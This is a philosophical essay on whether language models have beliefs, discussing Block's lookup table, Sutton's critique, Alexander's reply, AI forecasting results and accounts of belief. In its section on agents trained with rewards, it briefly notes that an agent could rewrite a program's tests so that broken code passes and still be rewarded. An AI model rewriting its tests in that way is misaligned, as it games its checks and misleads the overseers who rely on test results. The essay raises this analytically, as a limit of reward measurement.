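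*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) defines pattern matching precisely. Two pieces of input are functionally equivalent if swapping one for the other never changed the output in the examples seen so far. Pattern matching is generalising by making such swaps. Suppose a model has seen that (2 + 3) × 9 is 45, and has seen 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 give the same answers in several other sums. It can answer (1 + 4) × 9 correctly by substitution, without adding or multiplying. But it cannot answer (6 + 8) × 9 this way if nothing in its examples connects 6 + 8 with a piece it has seen in front of "× 9". The paper treats pattern matching as one of several kinds of generalisation, and finds signs that standard networks do it by giving equivalent pieces similar internal representations.

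On this definition, a system can match patterns and still answer questions it has never seen. How far it can go beyond its examples matters more, and is often hard to judge from the outside. In *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues), Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, describes giving GPT-3 a few examples from a language she had just invented. The model worked out the rule. She asked whether it was generalising or merely combining things it had already seen, and had begun to doubt that the two are easy to separate.

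### Block's argument

Block didn't expect anyone to build his table. He meant it as a counterexample to the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. His argument goes like this:

1. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many of them in an hour. So there is a finite number of possible hour-long typed conversations.
2. A large enough team with enough time could therefore, in principle, list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
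3. A simple machine could store the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin that way, picks one and prints the next line. It does the same after each further sentence.
4. This machine can respond sensibly to anything anyone types for an hour.
5. The machine has no intelligence. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", because people thought of every clever thing it prints.
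6. So the ability to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Step 5 is the obvious one to dispute, because it relies on intuition. Block supports it with the story of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once people know this, they stop taking the games as evidence that Jones is good at chess. I find this fairly convincing, but it shows only that someone else's skill can explain a performance, not what it takes to have the skill oneself. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that Block's machine does lack intelligence, but that its linguistic behaviour shows this without any appeal to its internal processes.

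Block considered the related objection that a machine with recorded answers couldn't discuss this week's news. He replied that an intelligent person stranded on an island for 25 years couldn't either. The same reply applies to language models whose training data stop at a certain date.

Block objects to the lookup table because someone had already written each particular reply. His objection can easily seem to cover language models too, since people built them and wrote their training text. A reader of an essay about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, made this complaint, comparing the model's apparent intelligence to a distorted reflection of the people whose writing it was trained on. But Block explicitly rejects the general principle that a machine's intelligence belongs to the people who made it. If engineers give a machine ways of learning and solving problems, he says, the intelligence it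 shows is its own, just as a child's is despite the parents' efforts.

If Block is right, we can't tell from a transcript alone whether a language model has beliefs, however good the conversation is. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) revives his machine, now usually called Blockhead, for this reason. Whether an actual model resembles a lookup table is a separate question, and we have much more than intuition to help answer it.

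### Why a network cannot be a table of sentences

Block accepted that his table might be physically impossible. He used an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and assumed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might need 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings. But he said his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible.

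Real networks have to be physically possible, so for them the numbers matter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which is roughly the size of GPT-2's, the number of different sequences of 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴.

Gemma 4's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰⁸ different 20-token sequences. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no network can store a separate entry for each sequence.

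This slightly overstates the case, because nearly all of those sequences are gibberish and a table could leave them out. But a table of only the sensible sentences, which Block puts at 10¹⁵, would still need a thousand entries for every weight in a network with a trillion weights. A training text of 20 trillion tokens could contain at most 2% of those sentences. There are 10³⁰ possible pairs of them, and the share that any training text could contain is practically zero. Yet people constantly type new combinations into language models and usually get sensible answers. The models must therefore be applying something they learned from some sentences to others.

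*Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12. The table doesn't include 13 × 12, but someone who knows how to multiply can work it out.

Networks also memorise. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an experiment on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network first stored the answers to the sums it had seen, then learned a general method that also worked on new sums, and later lost the stored answers. A much larger model trained on ordinary text may well do both at once, memorising a famous poem while working out a sum. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reviews experiments on models' behaviour and internal workings and concludes, with some qualifications, that the models do more than memorise and repeat common patterns.

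The counting argument doesn't show that a model learns about the world. ELIZA also generalised, since a single template could handle any sentence of the form "I am BLAH". The student who memorised that Wilkinsen is "retropositional" could learn to apply the word to new novels in the professor's style and get good marks. A language model could likewise learn which kinds of words follow which, well enough to write fluent new sentences, without being able to tell which of them are true. To find out whether a model has learned about the world, people have to check what it gets right and wrong.

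### GPT-2 and the air conditioner

In *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, Summers-Stay (2020) tried to do this for GPT-2. The work is now dated, because GPT-2 was a base model, small by current standards, with 1.5 billion weights, text-only input and no post-training. But the essay separates several failures that people still tend to confuse, some of which have lasted better than others.

Summers-Stay grants that GPT-2 had no senses and probably no conscious experience of things like redness. If understanding requires senses or conscious experience, GPT-2 understood nothing. But people also understand things they have only read about, such as what it was like to fight in the Vietnam War. Summers-Stay calls this "abstract understanding", as opposed to the "real understanding" that comes from having been there. Teachers test for abstract understanding by asking students to define an idea, use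 it in a sentence, give details about it, summarise it or answer questions about it in their own words.

In one test, GPT-2 was given a sentence in which Indiana Jones ducks on entering a cave to avoid being "decapitated", and was asked what the word means. The first ten answers included "to chop off", "cut off" and "to be killed", but only one mentioned a head, and another was about a ship's captain who died in the cave. Summers-Stay concludes that GPT-2's concept was approximately right. That seems a fair description of the answers, but definitions are a weak test of whether a belief predicts experience, because the student in Yudkowsky's essay could also define "resublimation" to the professor's satisfaction. Current assistants define "decapitated" correctly, which by itself shows only that they have the right connections between words.

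A better test used four sentences, which say that people either need or don't need their air conditioner on either a hot day or a lovely day. A model that has learned what air conditioners are for should give higher probabilities to "need" with "hot" and to "don't need" with "lovely". Summers-Stay reports that GPT-2 did worse than chance on problems of this kind. It had learned to associate air conditioners with hot days, but it gave a sentence and its opposite similar probabilities. The difference between them in bits was therefore close to zero, as one would expect of a floating belief.

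GPT-2 wrote that polar bears live in the Arctic more often than it wrote that they don't. Summers-Stay attributes this to "are found" being a more common phrase than "are not found". If so, the model often wrote the truth only because people usually phrase true statements positively. It could also contradict itself within a sentence, such as one that began in favour of recycling and ended against it.

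Newer models largely avoid this failure. A single misplaced "not" can ruin a proof, so the recent OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics could hardly have done so if it treated a statement and its negation as nearly the same. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, most participants also took GPT-5 for the human after 15-minute conversations, which would be difficult for a model that kept contradicting itself mid-sentence to achieve.

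GPT-2's tendency to adopt whatever views its prompt suggested persisted in later models. Askell found that GPT-3 would write as Sarah and praise science if the prompt introduced her as someone who likes it, or write as Bob and disparage science if the prompt said he thinks it is nonsense. Askell concluded that GPT-3 had no coherent belief state across contexts. The persona prompts in the Turing test rely on the same flexibility, since a few instructions were enough to make GPT-4.5 write as an introverted young person. Post-training gives an assistant a more settled character by default, and researchers now systematically test how consistent its answers are. But what a model writes in an assigned role is still poor evidence of what it believes.

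GPT-2's inconsistency about who was president is the failure that has changed least. When Summers-Stay gave GPT-2 a sentence beginning "The current President of the United States is named", it mostly continued with Barack Obama, but other prompts produced text in which Donald Trump was president. Both names had fairly high probabilities throughout. Summers-Stay points out that a person who noticed such a conflict in their own mind would try to resolve it, but GPT-2 had no way to.

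The conflict came from the training text, which people had written over several years. Any model that learns from old documents faces the same problem, which is why Jones and Bergen gave their models news stories from after their training data ended. But GPT-2 may not have been making a mistake at the task OpenAI had trained it on. Some of the documents that name the current president date from Obama's time in office and others from Trump's, so a good predictor of undated text should divide its probability between them, even though that division is wrong as an answer to who was president in 2020.

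## Whether predicting text amounts to predicting the world

GPT-2's split between two presidents may have been a good prediction of text, but it was a poor answer about 2020. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks this gap between predicting text and being right about the world affects everything language models do. Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. He made his case in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

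### Sutton's argument and Patel's replies

Sutton's view of knowledge is close to Yudkowsky's view of beliefs. In his account, an animal experiences a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and all its knowledge is about what will follow its actions or which events tend to follow others in that stream. It can test this knowledge by comparing its predictions with what happens next. A language model learns from what people wrote, so it learns to predict what a person would say. If something unexpected then happens, the model isn't surprised and doesn't change. Sutton concludes that language models have no model of the world and only mimic people, who do have one.

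Patel objected that you can ask a model what it expects a user to say next, and it will tell you. Sutton replied that the model is only answering a question and doesn't expect anything in a substantial sense, because it would carry on unchanged if the user said something else. Patel then pointed out that models are trained by predicting the next token and correcting the weights when the prediction is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is an action, the thing the model ought to say, whereas a real prediction would be about what the world does in response.

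This answer doesn't fit training very well. During training, the model predicts text that someone else has already written, and its predictions can't change that text. Sutton makes this point himself less than a minute later, when he says next-token prediction isn't a goal because predicting the tokens doesn't influence them. But a token that the model can only predict, not influence, is much more like an observation than an action. The next token becomes an action only after training, when software draws it from the model's probabilities and shows it to somebody.

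Sutton's case is stronger for a model that people are already using. A network computes probabilities at every position in its input, including for the user's words, though the software normally discards those. Suppose the woman with the rubber ball types that she let go and it "hung in the air". A base model might have given those words a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is a loss of about 13.3 bits. In one sense, then, her report surprises the model, and nothing comparable happened in ELIZA. But the loss no longer changes the weights, as it would have in training.

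Patel's other reply was that models revise within a context. A model working on a mathematics problem may write out one approach, notice that it is the wrong way to think about the problem, and start again. Sutton simply repeated that models make no changes based on what happens. Here he seems to be wrong, or at least to mean something narrower than he said, because a rule can stay fixed while its predictions change with the evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for a coin of unknown bias, is an example:

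P(heads next) = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

The formula gives 1/2 before any tosses and 61/102, or about 0.6, after 60 heads in 100 tosses. The formula stays the same, but its output depends on how the coin has landed. Similarly, a network with fixed weights can change its predictions based on what is in its context window. After the woman's report, a decent model should give a much higher probability to a second ball also hanging in the air, since she may be in orbit.

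The model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, whereas the systems Sutton favours store everything they learn in their weights. This forgetting is a serious practical limitation, but it is a weak reason to deny that the model predicts anything. A man with severe amnesia, who can't form new long-term memories, would still be astonished by a ball that hung in the air. Few people would say he had no expectations about balls merely because he later forgot the incident.

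### "Next-token predictor" as a description of training

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that knowing what a process selected for doesn't tell you what goes on inside the thing it produced. He is responding to a simpler version of Sutton's view, held by many people, that a system trained to predict tokens can only be predicting tokens. Alexander compares training to evolution, which shaped humans to survive and reproduce. Someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either, and a monk can even use a brain that evolved for reproduction to decide to be celibate.

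Alexander admits that this comparison mixes up two levels, and he offers another that he thinks is closer. AI companies correspond to evolution, since both set up a learning process that fills in most of the content itself. Training on tokens corresponds to a process in the brain that predicts the next piece of sensory input and adjusts the connections between neurons when the prediction fails. Alexander relies rather heavily on this account, though how much of the brain works this way is a question for neuroscientists. A man who meets a tiger will predict the next few seconds better if he knows that tigers pounce, so a process that only improves predictions can teach him about tigers. Training on text might do the same for a model.

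His example from inside a model comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network has to track how many characters the line already contains. Giving each possible count its own dimension would take about a hundred dimensions, and a single number would be too imprecise. The network instead arranges the counts along a spiral in six dimensions and, in effect, rotates the spiral to compare the current length with the expected one. It is therefore computing something about the line, not just looking up which token usually comes next.

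The finding is less helpful for deciding whether a network knows anything about tigers, because the length of a line is a fact about text, and a network could count characters perfectly without learning anything about the world beyond the page. Alexander shows that training on prediction doesn't rule out a model of the world, which is enough to refute the claim that language models are "just" next-token predictors. But a network might also build elaborate internal machinery just to predict an English professor's jargon.

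The analogy with the brain is weakest in how predictions are tested, which is the point Sutton cares about most. If the man expects the tiger to go left and it goes right, he sees that he was wrong. Training compares a model's predictions with what somebody wrote about a tiger, and that person may never have seen one. The man can also turn his head or throw a stone and see what changes, whereas the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts. Alexander briefly mentions the difference between tokens and sense data but defers discussing it.

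### The professor's phrase and the weather log

How much that difference matters depends on the text. Suppose a model's training text includes hundreds of essays by Yudkowsky's imaginary professor and the professor's students. Early in training, when an essay calls Wilkinsen "retropositional" and is about to give the reason, the model gives the phrase "alienated resublimation" a probability of 0.001. (The phrase is several tokens long, so this is the product of their probabilities.) Later in training it gives 0.8. The loss on the phrase falls from 9.97 bits to 0.32, a saving of

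log₂ (0.8 / 0.001) = log₂ 800 ≈ 9.6 bits

every time the phrase appears. This is a large improvement, and the model has picked up something true about how people in that department write. It has picked up nothing about the novels. If someone showed it a page of Wilkinsen and a page by another author, the association between the two phrases would not help it tell which was which.

Now suppose the training text also includes a weather station's log. Every hour an observer reads the barometer and the rain gauge, and writes down the air pressure and either "rain" or "dry". It rains in 20% of the hours. A model that has learned only this has an average loss of 0.72 bits on the last word of each entry. In one hour out of five, the pressure has just dropped sharply, and it rains in 60% of those hours and 10% of the others. A model that uses the earlier pressure readings can cut its average loss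 by 0.15 bits, to 0.57 bits per entry.

That is about a sixtieth of the saving on the professor's phrase, but it depends on something outside the text. The observer wrote "rain" because there was rain in the gauge. Over a long enough log, a model can save those 0.15 bits only if rain tends to follow a fall in pressure. Sutton's distinction between predicting what a person would say and predicting what will happen doesn't support his argument here, because the only good way to predict what the observer will write is to predict the weather. The two cases show that the number of bits saved doesn't indicate whether a model has learned about the world.

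The model still learns about the weather through an instrument and an observer who writes down the readings. If leaves block the rain gauge every October, the log will record dry Octobers, and a model that predicts "dry" will have a lower loss than one that correctly predicts rain. If the observer tends to sleep through the 4 a.m. reading and copy the one from 3 a.m., the model will learn to predict the copied reading. If the observer makes up the whole log, the word "rain" in it is no more tied to observation than "resublimation" is.

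Information theory gives this a precise form. Let *W* be the weather, *T* the text and *M* a trained model that has had no contact with the weather except through the text. Then

I(*M*; *W*) ≤ I(*T*; *W*),

where I is the number of bits that knowing one thing tells you, on average, about another. Training can lose information about the weather but can't add any that the text didn't carry. For the word "retropositional" and the contents of the novels, the right-hand side is zero.

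Predicting text amounts to predicting the world only to the extent that events caused the text, or that the two share a cause, as when the same low pressure leads to yesterday's forecast and today's rain. Most writing falls somewhere between the professor's essays and the weather log, and one sentence often mixes the two. If a match report begins "City won 3–1 in a pulsating encounter", the goals explain the score and the habits of sports journalists explain the adjective. Log loss adds up the model's errors on both without distinguishing them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has claimed that predicting text well enough means understanding the reality behind it, but the weather log example can't establish that much.

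### Forecasting events after the training data end

A more direct test is to ask a model about events that nobody could have reported before its training data ended. The model can't recall the answers, and knowing how people phrase things will rarely be enough to work them out.

The forecasting website Metaculus has run tests of this kind since 2024. AI systems, which it calls bots, give probabilities for the same questions as professional forecasters, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. For the spring 2026 season, Metaculus compared ten professionals with ten bots on 99 questions, choosing the bots that had done best on a separate set. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It then combined each team's forecasts by taking the median for yes-or-no questions and an average for numerical ones.

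The teams' scores are closely related to log loss. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams assigned to the actual outcome. Dividing by 69.3 converts it to bits, though the conversions below are approximate because some questions were numerical or multiple-choice. Wilson (2026) lists the scores for all six seasons in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

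| Season | Professionals' average lead, points per question | Roughly, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | 0.16 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | 0.13 |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | 0.26 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.03 | 0.29 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 0.004 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 1.2 times as high as the bots did. By summer 2026, the difference was about a quarter of one per cent. If the two teams were equal, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 94% of the time, so Wilson says the summer results aren't enough to confirm that the professionals were ahead. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals still took the top four places in summer 2026 and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

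Bots have also beaten the public in a forecasting contest. Hundreds of entrants compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament that rewards whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot came third. In the Cup that ended in September, bots came first, second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, one question was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius. The article also notes that entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that four months is short compared with the years many institutions have to plan for.

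These results are hard to reconcile with Sutton's statement that language models can't predict what will happen. The systems behind them learned mostly from text, and they now forecast elections and oil prices about as well as professional forecasters. Sutton could correctly reply that the bots are more than bare language models.

### What retrieval, scaffolding and the choice of questions contribute

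The bots that Metaculus builds for comparison don't have to rely on old training data. Each prompt contains the question, the exact rules for deciding the answer, today's date and a long summary of recent news. It also includes instructions to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer might turn out to be yes or no. The model can therefore make a forecast about Tesla's latest quarter without having been trained on any news about it. But because the summary doesn't contain the answer, the model has to rely on its own sense of how often companies miss their targets and how slowly things usually change. These are expectations about the world, whether or not we call them beliefs.

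Retrieval, or finding documents and putting them into the context window, probably accounts for part of the bots' success. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that a model can do in half an hour what would take the forecaster a week of research. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government PDFs for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. A bot that reads this much can match a professional without better judgment, and the same writer thinks AI judgment is generally worse. The choice of search service seems to matter little, since Metaculus found that eleven bots using the same model with different search arrangements scored about the same. That doesn't show how they would have done without search.

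Scaffolding is the software around the model that splits up a question, sends parts of it to different models and combines their answers. Metaculus's simple bots ran one search, asked the same model five times and combined the answers. The best of them came second in the second quarter of 2025, so Metaculus concluded that the underlying model mattered most. After a survey of developers later that year, Metaculus reported that scaffolding made a much larger difference once everyone was using a leading model. By spring 2026, none of its simple bots reached the top ten. Still, scaffolding needn't be expensive. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the September Cup, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

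A bot can also do well by copying people's forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even if the news behind the move is meaningless. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is a good one. A system that repeats the market price is predicting what people think, which is what Sutton says language models do in general. The institute also had to extrapolate from human forecasts that it last collected in 2024. The FutureEval comparison avoids that problem, and its hidden forecasts prevent the most direct copying. However,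 a bot that searches the web may still find a betting market on a similar question.

The bots' success may not extend to every kind of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026), Alexander separates ordinary questions, such as whether the Democrats will win an election, from conditional ones, such as how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind the best human forecasters.

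Conditional questions are closer to what Sutton means by knowledge, because much of that knowledge is about what will happen if you do something. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect rain, but holding the needle up won't prevent it. A model could predict every entry in the weather log about as well as the data allow and still get this wrong, because the log has no record of anyone trying it.

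### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments do contain such interventions. In a survey experiment, researchers show a message to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then compare the groups' average answers. Because chance alone decided who saw the message, the difference is an estimate of the message's effect.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 70 of these experiments, all with nationally representative samples of Americans. For each one, they gave the model the material that participants saw and had it simulate the answers of people of various ages, backgrounds and political views. They then calculated

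predicted effect = average simulated answer with the message − average simulated answer without it

and compared this with the real effect. Over 476 effects, the correlation was 0.85, at least as good as the accuracy of human forecasters. For studies that were still unpublished, and so could not have been in the training data, it was 0.90. GPT-4 had no news summary and no scaffolding to speak of, so apart from the description of each experiment, whatever it was using came from its weights.

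The research team published a later version of the study in *Nature* in July 2026. taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* reports that GPT-4 usually got the direction of the effects right but overestimated their size about twofold. Human forecasters made the same mistake. Predictions can correlate highly with the real effects and still be too large. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 4 points and the predictions are 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1. A policymaker could use those predictions to choose the most effective of three messages, but would be badly misled about whether any of them was worth the money.

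GPT-4 also did much worse on a second set of 15 large studies that included field experiments. Sutton might well have expected this. Survey experiments measure what people say in reply to a question, so predicting the result is the same task as predicting what people would say. Field experiments more often measure what people do, such as whether they turn up for a vaccination. But expert forecasters did only about as well as the model on the second set, so those results may just be harder for anyone to predict.

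### Agents that see the results of their actions

Unlike forecasting bots and simulated survey participants, an agent influences the events it predicts. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program. The agent edits a file and runs the program's tests, and the computer returns a message that the file doesn't exist. After reading this message, the agent is more likely to take some next steps, such as listing the files in the folder, and less likely to take others. Within the task, an agent can therefore predict something, find out that it was wrong and act differently, which is most of what Sutton says language models never do.

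Developers can make some of this permanent with reinforcement learning. During post-training, the agent attempts the same task several times, and software gives each attempt a reward *R*, for example 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. In a simple version of the method, each attempt then changes every weight by

*w* ← *w* + η · (*R* − *b*) · ∂ log P(attempt)/∂*w*,

where P(attempt) is the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote and *b* is the average reward over all the attempts. If two attempts out of eight succeed, *b* is 0.25. The successful attempts count for +0.75 each and the failures for −0.25 each, so the model becomes more likely to write what worked and less likely to write what didn't.

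This is no longer imitation, since the tests determine which attempts count as good, and no person need have written anything like those attempts. When Patel mentioned models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training of this sort, Sutton accepted that a model might have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics is different, because finding a proof means working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas nobody can work out the empirical world in advance, so an agent has to learn it. That seems right, but repairing programs is partly empirical too. An agent can't determine by reasoning alone whether the latest version of a library still accepts an old command, so it finds out by trying.

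However, the weights receive little information from these attempts. If a quarter of them succeed, learning whether one did conveys about 0.8 bits, even if the computer printed thousands of words of error messages. Developers commonly leave that output out of the training calculation, so the network gets no direct training in predicting what the computer will do. Patel worried in the interview that a reward carries too little information to teach anyone a job. Sutton agreed that reward is a small part of it. In his design, one component of the agent learns what follows from what, using everything the agent senses. With the rubber ball, it would learn where the ball lands and how high it bounces, as well as whether letting go of it earned a point.

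Like the weather, an agent's success is measured through an instrument, in this case the tests. Unless the developers have guarded against it, an agent that rewrites the tests so that a broken program passes gets the same reward as one that repairs the program. The formula then makes both behaviours more likely.

The companies that build forecasting bots correct them differently. They give a bot only the information available on some past date and ask it about an event whose outcome they already know. If it does badly, they adjust its instructions and sources but leave the model's weights unchanged. The Hindustan Times points out that no human forecaster can do this, because a person can't forget the outcome and try again.

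Little of this normally happens while an agent is working. Sutton's main example of what developers can't put in beforehand is the details of a particular workplace, such as what the people there like rather than what people like on average. If an agent finds out on Monday that one client hates phone calls, it can use this on Tuesday only if it or someone else saved a note.

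## What would make a model's internal state a belief

The forecasting bots' accuracy doesn't show that anything inside a bot is a belief. The issue is easier to see with a settled question, such as what the capital of Australia is. A current assistant will answer "Canberra". The friend who watched the rubber ball would probably say the same, and most people would say that he believes it. Philosophers disagree about what must be true of him, besides his giving that answer, for him to believe it, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about whether the model believes it too.

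### Three accounts of belief

On a representational account, the friend believes that Canberra is the capital because some state of his brain has that content and guides what he says and does. An atlas has the same content, but that content doesn't guide any behavior. Whether the model believes this too depends on what happens in the network between the question and the answer. The model has the belief if its activations encode the fact and the network would use the same encoding to plan a trip to the Australian parliament, but not if the network only links "Canberra" to "capital of Australia" as a stock phrase.

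On a dispositional account, a belief is a pattern in what someone does and would do. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes thoughts and feelings in the pattern. Someone who believes that Canberra is Australia's capital would say "Canberra" in a quiz, infer that the parliament isn't in Sydney, and feel surprised to read that it is. An assistant can give the answer and draw the inference, and the network gives "Sydney" a low probability, but the assistant may not feel anything. Schwitzgebel allows for in-between cases, where someone fits the pattern too well for us to say they don't believe something, but not well enough for us to say they do. A model that has the behaviour without the experience might be one of these cases.

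Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour well enough. To take what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, you assume that the system is rational, assign it beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what they recommend. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a recent version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who credit assistants with a desire to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus whatever goals the prompt adds. Someone who also credits the assistant with the belief that Australia's parliament is in Canberra can predict that it will correct a tourist who plans to see the parliament in Sydney. The method needs some standard of rationality because, as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, sufficiently bizarre beliefs would fit any behaviour.

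These accounts differ sharply on Block's lookup table. Treating the table as a believer predicts its replies very well, so a simple interpretationist has to accept that it believes Canberra is Australia's capital. A representationalist can deny this, because the table has a separate entry for each conversation and no single state that all the replies depend on.

### Shanahan's argument against the bare model

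The best-known case against beliefs in language models comes from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, doesn't commit himself to any account of belief. He asks whether people would still want to use the word once they saw how the system works. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A bare language model, meaning the network and its weights alone, only estimates what text is likely to come next.
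2. Knowing that "Canberra" is likely to follow "The capital of Australia is" is different from knowing that Canberra is the capital.
3. A system can have beliefs about the world only if it can tell truth from falsehood, which includes updating appropriately on evidence from the world.
4. A bare model has no access to the world, and no other standard, such as agreement with other speakers, to measure its words against.
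5. So a bare model has no beliefs.

Shanahan supports step 2 with a nursery rhyme. A model can predict that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. The model also completes a sentence about Frodo's journey home in the same way as one about the first man on the Moon, although only the second is about the real world. He accepts that a model "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but people who say that Wikipedia knows something are speaking loosely.

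This conclusion is about the bare model alone, and Shanahan goes on to consider larger systems. He reaches the same conclusion about a simple chatbot, because the software that manages its turns in the conversation gives it no way to check anything. He is more tempted to speak of belief in a system that regularly consults a source like Wikipedia and has its weights edited to keep its facts right. He is also more comfortable using the word for an imagined system that makes guesses about a picture, checks them and retrains on its mistakes. The image models of the time had fixed weights, and might say "dog" because there was a kennel in the picture. Shanahan also discusses a robot that used a language model to choose actions such as fetching a sponge. It interacted with the world, but he still advises caution because its use of language was so limited.

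Some of these exceptions have since become ordinary products. An agent that looks up the address of the Australian parliament and corrects its own answer has something to check its words against. But its weights usually don't change, whereas Shanahan's Wikipedia system would have updated its own. By his standard, current agents are somewhere between the bare model, which he doesn't think has beliefs, and the systems he thinks might have them.

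### Replies to Shanahan

Levinstein and Herrmann reply, much as Alexander does, that a system's task doesn't determine how the system does it. An investor may care only about profit, but she will still have beliefs about which firms will do well, because those beliefs help her make money. As step 2 says, knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing a fact, but a network might use knowledge of facts to predict the next word.

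This shows only that a model could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that tracking the truth isn't useful for every task, and it isn't useful for predicting the jargon of Yudkowsky's English professor. Their reply also doesn't refute steps 3 and 4. A prisoner in solitary confinement can't look anything up, but he still believes that Canberra is Australia's capital, so a lack of present access to the world isn't enough to rule out belief. Shanahan could answer that the prisoner would know how to check if somebody let him out. That seems right, but then the objection is about abilities, and a network that can use a search engine when software provides one has some of those abilities too.

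Goldstein and Levinstein make a more positive case, arguing that language models' internal states meet the conditions that philosophical theories set for representation. They leave open whether the models have the relevant dispositions, so their argument supports a representational account of belief in these models more than a dispositional one.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest in attributing beliefs to models. Their 2025 defence of AI cognition starts from the observation that models answer questions and make suggestions. Answering a question normally takes knowledge, and knowledge takes belief, so they conclude that models have both. They think it is a mistake to start from the low-level computation and declare that the system is "just" that. The weak point in their argument is the word "normally", because Block's table also seems to answer questions, so either it has beliefs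 or it doesn't really answer.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that "it's just predicting the next token" counts against belief only if the explanation by token prediction competes with the explanation by belief and is better. The two often don't compete. A neuroscientist could explain the friend's answer entirely by neurons, and few people would conclude that the friend has no beliefs. "Next-token prediction" also covers many different tasks, and predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task. Nor is the token explanation clearly better, because it would fit any output equally well. The claim that the assistant believes Canberra is Australia's capital, by contrast, implies that it will get a range of other questions right.

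The same group accepts that the argument works in some cases. Training on people's descriptions of their experiences could fully explain why a model writes that it feels surprised, whether or not it feels anything. On Schwitzgebel's account, the model's own reports are therefore poor evidence for the part of belief that involves feeling.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks a belief. A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word as two or three tokens rather than as individual letters. Models that had learned an old riddle, in which a surgeon turns out to be the injured boy's mother, still answered "his mother" when the riddle explicitly said that the mother had died in the crash. Similarly, many people will say that Moses took two of each animal onto the Ark, although it was Noah. But explaining away wrong answers could protect any claim about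 belief, as negative weight protected the phlogiston theory, unless the explanation also leads to new predictions. The token explanation implies that models will have trouble with letters but no special trouble with capital cities.

### Playing a part

A better sceptical argument than the one about tokens is that the ordinary assistant may itself be a part the model plays. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes the instruction "You are a staunch flat-earther" and a question about whether the Earth is a round globe. A model that plays along will say no, and nobody would take this for its own opinion. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital is saying what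 the Assistant would say, and it may not believe this any more than it believes the flat-earther's answer.

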